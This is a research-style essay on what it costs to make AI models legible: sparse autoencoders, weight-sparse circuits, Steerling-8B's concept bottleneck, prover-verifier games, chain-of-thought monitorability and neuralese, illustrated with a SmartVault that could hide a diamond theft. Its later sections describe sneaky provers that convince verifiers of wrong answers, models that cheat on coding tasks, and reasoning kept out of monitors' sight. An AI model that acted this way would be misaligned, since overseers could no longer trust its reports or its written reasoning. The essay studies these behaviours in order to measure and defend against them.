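These results concern training a finished model to behave better, so they may not apply to designs with a legible world model. But Canale also proves more generally that when a total cost is the sum of costs that grow at different rates, extrapolating from small models will underestimate it. Suppose 99% of the cost of a small legible model grows with the square root of its size and 1% grows with its size to the power of 1.5. Near that size, the total seems to grow with size to the power of 0.51. For a model 10,000 times larger, extrapolating from this rate would predict about a hundredth of the true cost, because the part that was 1% of the total would then be almost all of it.

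The cost can also grow over time if new algorithms help only the opaque design. At the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, a legible design that gained from new hardware and investment but not from better algorithms would fall behind by another factor of three each year. If it started with a cost factor of 2 and a lag of about 3.4 months, three years later its cost factor would be 54 and its lag about 20 months.

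### Tasks out of reach at any price

A cost factor is finite only if the constrained design can eventually match the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues do not calculate a compute-equivalent gain for some improvements, such as the programs that let language models play Minecraft or carry out chemistry experiments, because a model without them cannot do the task at all. A constraint can likewise make a task impossible. For the vault limited to 500 facts, the cost factor is infinite for any theft that depends on a fact outside those 500.

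A scaling law can hide this problem. Suppose a legible design's loss can never fall below 1.60, while the benchmark has already reached 1.55. If researchers assumed both designs had the same $L_0$, they would calculate a finite $k$ from the two measured losses, although no amount of training would close the gap.

Running more copies of a limited system may not help either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the assumption that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model of AI research therefore separates the share of tasks an AI can do from how efficiently it does them. The cost of a safe design can likewise be stated as a list of the tasks it cannot do and a cost factor for the rest. Averaging the two would hide the tasks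 it cannot do, which are its most important weakness.

### Different tests, different costs

A design's cost factor may vary widely between tests, even when the design can do every task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's extra training improved its instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have. The extra training gave no gain on many other language tests, and it lowered scores on some, such as translation. Leike notes that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. InstructGPT therefore had an alignment tax on translation but a large negative tax on the work its customers wanted.

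Improvements unrelated to safety vary just as much. Adding a system that looks up relevant text produced a 43-fold gain on one collection of text and almost none on another. Toolformer's gain of more than 20-fold did not extend to translation, even though its tools included a translator.

A lag measured in months also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. In subjects where progress is slower, the same shortfall in ability could take longer to make up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the test tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

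Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If horizons double more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, a design with half the real-work horizon of the design it is compared with is more than 3.6 months behind.

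For the SmartVault, the natural measure in a scaling law would be the average error in the predicted footage, but most of the pixels show walls and floor. A legible predictor might need ten times the compute to draw the shadows as accurately as an opaque one, but no extra compute to predict the diamond's location equally well. Conversely, a predictor with nearly perfect footage might miss the one small movement that reveals a theft. The overhead factors that researchers have measured for readable networks also depend on the tests they chose, so a vault's buyer would need a test based on thefts.

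## What has it cost to build neural networks that people can read?

For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao trained networks called sparse autoencoders to rewrite some of GPT-4's internal activity as a short list of features, many of which stood for recognisable things, and then to rebuild the activity from the list. When GPT-4 ran on activity rebuilt by the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million available features, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

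Developers can avoid this loss by running the original GPT-4 and reading the features alongside it. The tenfold figure is better understood as a measure of how much the features leave out. If the SmartVault's owner relied on features like these, the features could leave out the theft.

Later research has cast doubt on the features that autoencoders find. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 report from Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders that started from different random numbers found different features. Random baselines also did as well as trained autoencoders on some standard tests. Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features, which is another reason for researchers to skip the autoencoder.

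*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a related tool, which describes how readable features in different layers of a network affect each other. In a toy network whose workings the researchers already knew, the tool could replace a chain of steps with direct links from the first step to the last, which gave the right answers but hid the steps in between. Such an explanation might show the owner of a vault that a plan leads to good footage without showing that the plan works by tampering with the camera.

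### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI then tried to make networks readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. A weight sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, so a weight of zero removes the connection. In an ordinary "dense" network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The researchers expected a neuron with only a few dozen connections to be easier to understand.

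Training starts with a dense network and removes connections gradually. After every step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the correct token depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string. To find the circuit behind a task, a search program switches off as many parts of the network as it can while keeping the model's loss on the task at a target level. Switching off a part means fixing it at its average activity. The usual target loss is 0.15, which means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 86%. The circuit's size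 is the number of connections that remain. For any given loss on the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit is sufficient for this task, and the model does badly without it.

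A second circuit detects whether the current text is in a simple list or in a list inside another list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text instead of counting the brackets. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would strengthen it. Both changes caused the model to make mistakes.

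The owner of a SmartVault would want this kind of understanding because it would help them predict failures that nobody has seen yet. But each circuit took a researcher about a day of work, and the team chose its three circuits because they looked simple.

### Why sparse networks need so much compute

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer would need almost three years to make up a 100-fold difference and more than four years to make up a 1,000-fold difference. Better algorithms could shorten the wait if they also worked for sparse models.

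If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller and easier to read, but worsens the model's predictions. Developers can improve both readability and predictions by making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights, because each neuron then has fewer connections and training can place them in more positions. But almost all of the wider network's weights are zero, and computers still take time to process them.

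AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they are poorly suited to networks whose weights are mostly zero. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits specialised for this multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains only about 33 nonzero weights, but the specialised circuits process the whole block. The chip's general-purpose circuits can skip the zeros. Gao and colleagues found that these circuits are the better choice when less than 1% of the weights are nonzero, but using them means giving up more than nine-tenths of the chip's speed.

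Training also takes extra compute and memory. To decide which weights to keep, the training program calculates an update for every weight, including those it is about to set to zero. It also stores a running record of past updates for every weight. Gao and colleagues tried shrinking this record, but the models learned noticeably worse. Starting with a dense network also helps the models learn, but it would be extremely expensive at a larger scale.

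A chip designed for sparse networks would reduce the disadvantage but could not eliminate it. Each nonzero weight would need its own path from memory to the circuit that uses it, and the wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the capabilities of leading models.

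The factor of 100 to 1,000 could still fall. Many neurons in the sparse models never become active, which wastes training, and the team chose to run experiments quickly rather than rebuild its software for efficiency. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the inefficiency "a terrible cost" but accepts it because it makes the circuits very clean. The project was designed to study circuits, so its figures don't show how efficiently somebody could build a readable model as a product.

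More training lowered the sparse models' loss but generally made their circuits larger, so it does not solve the problem either. The published trade-off curve stops at 14.8 million nonzero weights, and Gao and colleagues say that going beyond tens of millions while keeping the models interpretable remains a challenge. A developer who tried to close the gap with extra compute might therefore lose some of the model's readability.

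### How readable are the sparse networks?

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated method in which a language model writes a short explanation of when a weight matters, then checks it on new data. This worked for 17 to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9% in two dense ones. The sparse models were more readable by this test, but most of their nonzero weights still lack a verified explanation.

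An outside replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but also found evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. This can happen because researchers isolate a circuit by fixing most of the network at its average activity. The smaller network that remains can do the task, but the full network might do it differently. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is imperfect and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

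OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests getting around the inefficiency either by developing training methods that use less compute or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes the second approach. Gao and colleagues made an early attempt at extraction by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of a dense model. When they changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second edit had a weaker effect. If this approach worked well, developers could keep running the efficient dense model and train a sparse one only to interpret it. They could also limit the sparse model to an important subject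 such as deception, which would save more compute.

### Steerling-8B and its labelled concepts

Guide Labs reports a far smaller cost for Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The company first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad ones such as sports to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. A smaller model then labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, one passage at a time.

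Steerling-8B is a variation on a concept bottleneck, a layer that forces a network's predictions through concepts with human-readable labels. In an ordinary language model, the last layer of the main network produces a list of numbers, $h$, from which a simple final step calculates a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B divides this list into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

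Here $\hat{k}$ is the combined contribution of the labeled concepts, and $\hat{u}$ is the combined contribution of 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is what remains. Because the final step only multiplies and adds, people can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a token's score. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

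Guide Labs measured how concepts affect performance by training models of different sizes with and without them, using several fixed amounts of compute. It tested autoregressive models, which predict one token at a time, and diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which fill in blocks of hidden tokens. It then fitted power laws to the best results. The size exponent in the table describes how quickly the best model size grows with compute, and the loss exponent describes how quickly the lowest loss falls. The loss floor is the estimated loss with unlimited resources.

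| | Size exponent | Loss exponent | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no concepts | 0.528 | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Autoregressive, with concepts | 0.621 | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion, no concepts | 0.632 | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.503 | −0.072 | 1.942 |

Guide Labs describes the difference for each type of model as a small offset that stays the same as scale increases. It also found that larger training runs made the concepts more accurate and increased their share of the model's predictions.

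But a change in an exponent means that the gap between the two designs changes as compute grows. Taken literally, the loss exponents imply that a thirtyfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 3.5% more for autoregressive concept models than for ordinary autoregressive models, and by about 6.5% more for diffusion concept models than for ordinary diffusion models. With enough compute, the concept models would be better than the ordinary ones.

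Guide Labs does not believe this either. It explains that the concept library is the same size in every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and makes that model perform unusually badly. Larger models then seem to improve faster than they do. The same distortion may explain the lower loss floors, since adding concepts to a model cannot make the text it reads more predictable. The size exponent for diffusion models with concepts is also uncertain, because an appendix gives it as 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in a table. If the first number is right, concepts raise the exponent instead of lowering it.

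These results are evidence against a penalty that grows quickly, at least at the scales Guide Labs tested. They do not show how much extra compute a concept model needs to match an ordinary one, which a developer would want to know. The largest sweep with concepts used about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much, and Guide Labs did not train a matching model without concepts. Guide Labs did predict Steerling-8B's loss from the smaller models to within 0.11, but this forecast error does not measure how much the concepts worsen the loss.

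The sweeps leave out the compute used to label the training text and the work of building the concept library. If the labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters, as Guide Labs' description suggests, labelling took roughly 2% as much compute as training Steerling-8B. Both would be less of a burden for a large developer, since many models could share the same labels.

### Comparison with other models

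Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard tests, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Guide Labs says these models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Even so, the best of them, OLMo 2, scores almost 16 percentage points higher than Steerling-8B.

The comparison does not isolate the concepts' effect on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and design. For example, Steerling-8B scores higher on average than LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek 7B only because of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Without that test, it averages 52.9%, compared with 54.0% for LLaMA 2 and 54.6% for DeepSeek. Guide Labs had added mathematics to Steerling-8B's later training after noticing that the model was weak at it, and its GSM8K score rose from 14% to 44%, an improvement unrelated to whether people can read the model.

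All of these results come from the company that built the model, and outside researchers do not seem to have published a test of its interpretability. *Steerling-8B*, a sceptical forum post about the release, asks whether training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labeled concepts have no effect on its decisions. Each concept does contribute to the sum that produces the final scores, which partly answers the question, but the rest of the network may already have determined the decision before that step.

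### What the labels leave out

The residual is defined as whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting the two sets of concepts, so the three parts always add up to $h$. In the finished model, the final step therefore receives exactly the numbers it would have received without any concepts. This makes a small loss in performance much less surprising. The concepts can lower performance only through their effect on training, for instance because Guide Labs randomly switches off some of the residual so that the model learns to rely on concepts.

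Guide Labs tried removing the residual from a smaller model, so that everything had to pass through concepts. The model's loss was much higher from the beginning and never recovered. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with four possible answers, was about 31% instead of 36%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual. This experiment is closer to a true test of a bottleneck than the headline comparison, and performance fell much more, even though most of the concepts had no labels.

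In the finished Steerling-8B, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. This figure includes both labeled concepts and unlabeled ones, which are three times as numerous. People can try to interpret an unlabeled concept afterwards by looking at which words it makes more likely, as Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* does, but this is the same kind of guesswork that the labels were supposed to replace.

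Information can also leak through a labeled concept. In Guide Labs' example, a concept called "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The contribution of "sports" could still be calculated exactly, but the label would not fully describe what that contribution meant. The company tries to limit leakage by feeding the correct labels into the model during part of its training. By the end of training, the model has to use its own predictions of the concepts, because nobody supplies correct labels when people use it. The company also penalizes overlap between labeled and unlabeled concepts, but this penalty detects only linear relationships, and it became less effective late in the main training run.

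Some of the labelled concepts don't make sense to people. In a study of 100 concepts, people saw the words most characteristic of each concept and judged whether they formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. People rated the automatically generated names higher than names written by other people, so the problem seems to be with some of the concepts rather than their names.

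Changing a concept does not always change the model's behaviour as expected. At first, roughly a third of the concepts Guide Labs tested never became active, however strongly the company pushed the model towards them. The company thinks this happened because the model had never been trained with such interventions. After Guide Labs added short periods of this training, the chosen concepts appeared more strongly in the model's writing.

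### A readable output and a readable world model

The two projects report such different costs because they constrain different things. Gao and colleagues limit every connection in the network, so the readable parts have to do the whole calculation. Guide Labs adds labels just before the final step, and the 32 layers before them can learn any computation that lowers the loss. Its concept module contains only about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Guide Labs says it does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

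A reader of Steerling-8B can see which topics contributed to a word, but this doesn't show what the model represents as true. The concept "theft" could contribute to a sentence saying that a thief took the diamond or to one saying that nobody did. The labels also come from a model that read the training text, so they describe what a reader would notice in a passage. If developers labeled the SmartVault's footage this way, a perfect fake would get the label "diamond", which is the same mistake the human simulator would make.

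Reading only the last layer can also miss facts that the predictor used earlier and then discarded, because that layer needs only the information that determines the next output. When the predictor predicts footage from a tampered camera, for example, its early layers might represent that the diamond is gone, while its last layer needs to represent only the image of a diamond. The owner could then read accurate labels on the last layer and still not know about the theft.

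The weight-sparse models come closer to a legible world model. The circuit for nested lists records how deep in a list the model is, and another circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. These are facts about a very small world, the Python program, and researchers can see how the model computes and uses them. A world model written entirely as computer code would be readable in the same sense if people could follow the code.

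The figure of 100 to 1,000 times the compute leaves out the time it takes people to read the circuits. At one day per circuit, a researcher would need about two working years to examine 500 facts about a vault, even if every circuit were as simple as the three that Gao and colleagues chose. The circuits for complex behaviour in a more capable model would be much larger, and Gao and colleagues expect that people might need AI to interpret them. They also think capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

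The compute figure could also overstate what the vault's owner needs, because weight sparsity is meant to make the whole mechanism readable. The owner could reject a bad plan after reading only where the diamond will be. Neither project tested a model with a complete set of labeled facts in the middle of its computation and no other route for information to reach the output, so Steerling-8B's small offset and the factor of 1,000 are not lower and upper bounds on the overhead of a legible world model.

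## What does it cost to make a model's reasoning and answers checkable?

If making a network readable is impractical, a developer could leave its inside opaque and constrain only what the model writes. The SmartVault would then present each plan with a written argument that the diamond will stay safe, for the owner to check. Many language models already write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two properties that this text needs. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output.

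### The prover-verifier game

Training can make a model's working harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

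Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the prover. Ideally, the prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts (completeness), and no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong one (soundness). Real models only approximate this. Each round of the game has two stages:

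1. The developers train a fresh verifier on problems with known answers, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers.
2. They train a fresh prover by reinforcement learning, assigning it at random to a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that convince it.

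The sneaky solutions become training data for the next verifier, so a trick that works in one round tends to fail in the next.

Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V \leq 0. \end{cases}$$

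A helpful prover therefore loses reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average. This pushes the prover towards solutions that are easy to check, which may make it less accurate. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it did not make the verifier consistently harder to fool.

### The legibility tax

By the end of the game, the helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model, and people could judge its solutions just as well. But it had gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax, citing Leike's essay on alignment taxes. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. Those figures would mean that the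 starting model solved about 40% of the problems and that the prover gets twice as many wrong as the model trained on correctness alone.

The verifier adds little compute. The game worked with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say that poor training settings could explain both failures, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for its prover. If so, extra training would not let a given reader check a sufficiently advanced model.

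Some of the tax may come from the experiment's design. One network played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the network was also learning to be sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may be too pessimistic because the prover had to use the same text to work out an answer and to justify it. They suggest that a second model could turn the first one's working into a readable solution. But grade-school problems have short, standard solutions, so the tax could be larger for harder work.

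### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built this second model. They first trained a solver, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, for correct answers alone. Then they trained a translator, based on the same model, to rewrite the solver's working as a clear solution with the same answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters tries to tell right answers from wrong ones. The solver never changes during the game, so training the translator to be legible cannot make the solver less accurate.

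On 1,024 test problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged collection of grade-school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. In Kim and Lee's rerun of the ordinary game, the prover was right only 22.3% of the time. That rerun probably exaggerates the advantage of the split, because it stopped after four rounds instead of eight and the prover had to write its proof without any separate working first. Kim and Lee say the lack of separate working could have been another main cause of the prover's low accuracy.

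The accuracy result also depends on a narrow definition of faithfulness. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, which 99.8% of translations did. This test is easy to pass because the translator's prompt contains the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it. A translation could pass even if its reasoning were completely different from the solver's.

One of Kim and Lee's examples shows the difference. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator calculates 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator calculates the same two numbers but answers 126. The working is the same in both and justifies neither answer. This is only one example, but Kim and Lee did not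 test whether people could check the translations. They have shown that the split preserves accuracy, but not that it makes solutions as legible as the original game did.

A translator also adds inference compute. If the translator is as large as the solver and writes about as much, translating an answer roughly doubles the compute, a tax of about 100% by Leike's measure. Translating only one answer in ten would reduce the tax to about 10%.

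### Paying for longer reasoning

Developers can also spend more compute on longer chains of thought without otherwise changing them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a second model, the monitor, can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint or cheated on a coding task. Across 24 test environments, models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and reading the reasoning was usually much more informative than reading only actions and answers.

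OpenAI then trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of 100, and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasons at length can perform about as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Choosing the smaller model takes extra inference compute and may still leave a small loss of capability. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both. It charts compute multipliers for particular examples but gives no general figure. Compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so a model a tenth as large that wrote 30 times as many tokens would use three times the compute. Users might also wait longer for an answer, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out.

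A smaller model is cheaper to train, so this tax should not make a design less competitive in training, but it could make it less competitive in performance. OpenAI describes replacing a large model that runs at low reasoning effort with a smaller one. If a task needs the largest model at full effort, a smaller model may not match it. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability on mathematics, science and coding problems similar to those in training.

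A cheaper option is to ask a model follow-up questions after it answers and read the reasoning it writes in reply. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this made models easier to monitor, especially those that had reasoned only briefly. Developers would pay for the extra tokens only when an answer needed closer inspection.

### Is the reasoning useful to a weaker reader?

Longer explanations are not always better. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small language models increasingly long portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The test covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles.

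The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems, but its reasoning ranked 11th of the 12 for usefulness to the small models. More accurate models tended to write slightly less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, but a model can do well on both. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first for usefulness and solved 70% of the problems, though its reasoning was relatively long. Average reasoning length ranged from 686 to 5,716 tokens across models, and longer reasoning was generally more useful. The ranking stayed fairly similar after the researchers corrected for length, so the small models were not benefiting from length alone.

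Less useful reasoning also made mistakes harder to catch. Roytburg and colleagues asked a small model to judge whether mathematical reasoning was correct. They rated it by F1 score, which rewards catching errors without raising false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, the small model scored 0.80 with Kimi K2's reasoning and 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's.

The 12 models differ in many other ways, so these differences don't measure a legibility tax. Developers mostly train such models to reach correct answers, and Roytburg and colleagues leave open whether also training for legibility would remove the trade-off. They also did not test whether reasoning that helps a small model helps a person.

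### Reasoning that is not in words

So far, we have assumed that the unaligned benchmark also reasons in words, but it may use what researchers call "neuralese", reasoning that stays in a network's internal numbers. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, describes neuralese as denser and faster than English but more opaque. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model while leaving less of its reasoning visible.

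The reported technique is recurrent depth, in which a model runs its internal activity through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model and reduces its need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and that he has said OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

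A developer who avoids such techniques gives up whatever they save. If recurrent depth halved the compute needed for some task, a developer who kept all of a model's reasoning in words would need twice as much compute as one who used recurrent depth, even if the first developer's model had not changed.

OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining and some changes of architecture improved models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase models' control over what they write in one. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A hybrid design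 might do some reasoning internally and write down the rest. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI companies, lists as an open question how much visibility such designs could preserve.

### What could the vault's owner check?

Checkable writing would help the SmartVault's owner when the safety of a plan follows from things the owner already knows. If the plan is to lock two doors, the owner could confirm from a floor plan that no other route leads to the diamond, without reading the predictor. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this kind of checking from explaining how a model reached its answer. The argument for the plan would still be sound even if the vault had found the plan in a different way.

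However, a written argument cannot establish every fact it relies on. A reader can find a wrong step in a mathematics solution by reading it, but can check a claim that the diamond will be on its pedestal only against the predicted footage. Roytburg and colleagues found a similar limit with graduate-level science questions. After they corrected for length, more useful reasoning did not help small models spot errors, probably because the models lacked the necessary scientific facts.

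The prover-verifier game would not solve this problem, because developers need to know the correct answers during training. If a well-hidden theft fooled them, the game would reward a human simulator for arguing convincingly that the diamond was there, and would count a truthful report of the theft as wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over to problems without known answers, but they tested only one set of mathematics problems.

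A legible world model would also let the owner look up facts that the vault had left out of its argument. A translator that doubles inference compute adds far less overhead than weight-sparse networks, which add 100- to 1,000-fold, but it does not give the owner that access. The owner might need both, though perhaps only a small part of the world model would have to be readable. If that part gave the diamond's predicted location, the owner would not have to take the most important premise on trust, and the vault could justify the rest of its plan in writing.

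## How can one estimate the cost of a legible world model that has not been built?

Nobody has yet trained a large world model that people can read throughout, so any estimate of its cost has to come from theory, expert judgment or much smaller models.

The theory suggests that making a world model legible takes extra resources, but it does not give the amount. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies world models that developers could use as simulated environments for testing an AI agent. Many different models can give an agent exactly the same experience, and some need much less memory than others. The paper shows that a model can be smaller still if it describes its states with quasi-probabilities, which work like probabilities but can be negative. A state with a negative probability does not correspond to any situation the world might be in, so the smaller model is harder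 to interpret. This result is about memory rather than training compute, and people might be unable to read even a model that uses only ordinary probabilities.

### Published estimates

The closest published figures come from Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It set out to build "gatekeepers", which would check an AI system's behaviour against a mathematical world model that people can audit. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) suggests that people saw this approach as needing 30 years of research and delivering 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. It also suggests that if the programme succeeded, people would expect 13 years and 6%, while the approach would actually need 10 years and deliver 20%.

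Even the best of these outcomes gives up four-fifths of the value. That would be a large loss of performance competitiveness, but we cannot infer from it how much extra compute a legible model needs, since a system can also earn less because people use it for fewer tasks. The figures illustrate a simplified game-theoretic model and are not measurements. They are also hard to interpret, because Dalrymple's target is more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value, but according to the chart's description, cooperation becomes rational only above 50%.

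The programme had planned to test whether training such systems could be economically competitive. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis for the programme, Ammann (2026) explains that the programme has cancelled its machine-learning arm and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and verification, partly because AI had advanced faster than expected. Ammann gives no new percentages and says it is hard to forecast how far these methods will reach. The effort needed to prove a system safe has historically scaled poorly with the system's size, although AI may change this.

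No published forecast seems to give a compute-equivalent cost for a complete legible world model. A researcher could produce such a forecast by training small models and extrapolating.

### A procedure

The researcher first decides what the model has to cover. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which describes the general approach behind gatekeepers, notes that a world model need not be complete and that the right level of detail depends on the safety requirement and how the system is used. A model for the SmartVault needs to include doors, people and the diamond, but perhaps not the weather.

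The unaligned benchmark should be the opaque model that the developer would otherwise build for the same job. Guide Labs chose a diffusion design for Steerling-8B partly because it makes the model easier to interpret, then compared diffusion models with and without concepts. This comparison isolates the effect of the concepts. But if a developer would otherwise have built an autoregressive model, any loss from switching to diffusion is also part of the cost of legibility.

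The next requirement is a test of legibility that training does not optimise for. In Guide Labs' test for language models, a second model rates from 1 to 5 how well each concept's label matches the words that the concept makes most likely. Nothing in the training directly rewards this match. Extrapolating from small models predicted a score of 3.87 for Steerling-8B, and the actual score was 3.77.

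Researchers testing the SmartVault should ask people about facts instead of words. They could stage thefts in a simulated vault, show people only the readable part of the world model, and record how often they correctly say where the diamond is. Some people should see a version with the labels swapped, to check whether they accept wrong labels. Guide Labs used decoys in a similar way when it asked people to rate names for concepts. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, while the decoys, which were names taken from related concepts, averaged 2.08 or 2.72, depending on how Guide Labs chose them.

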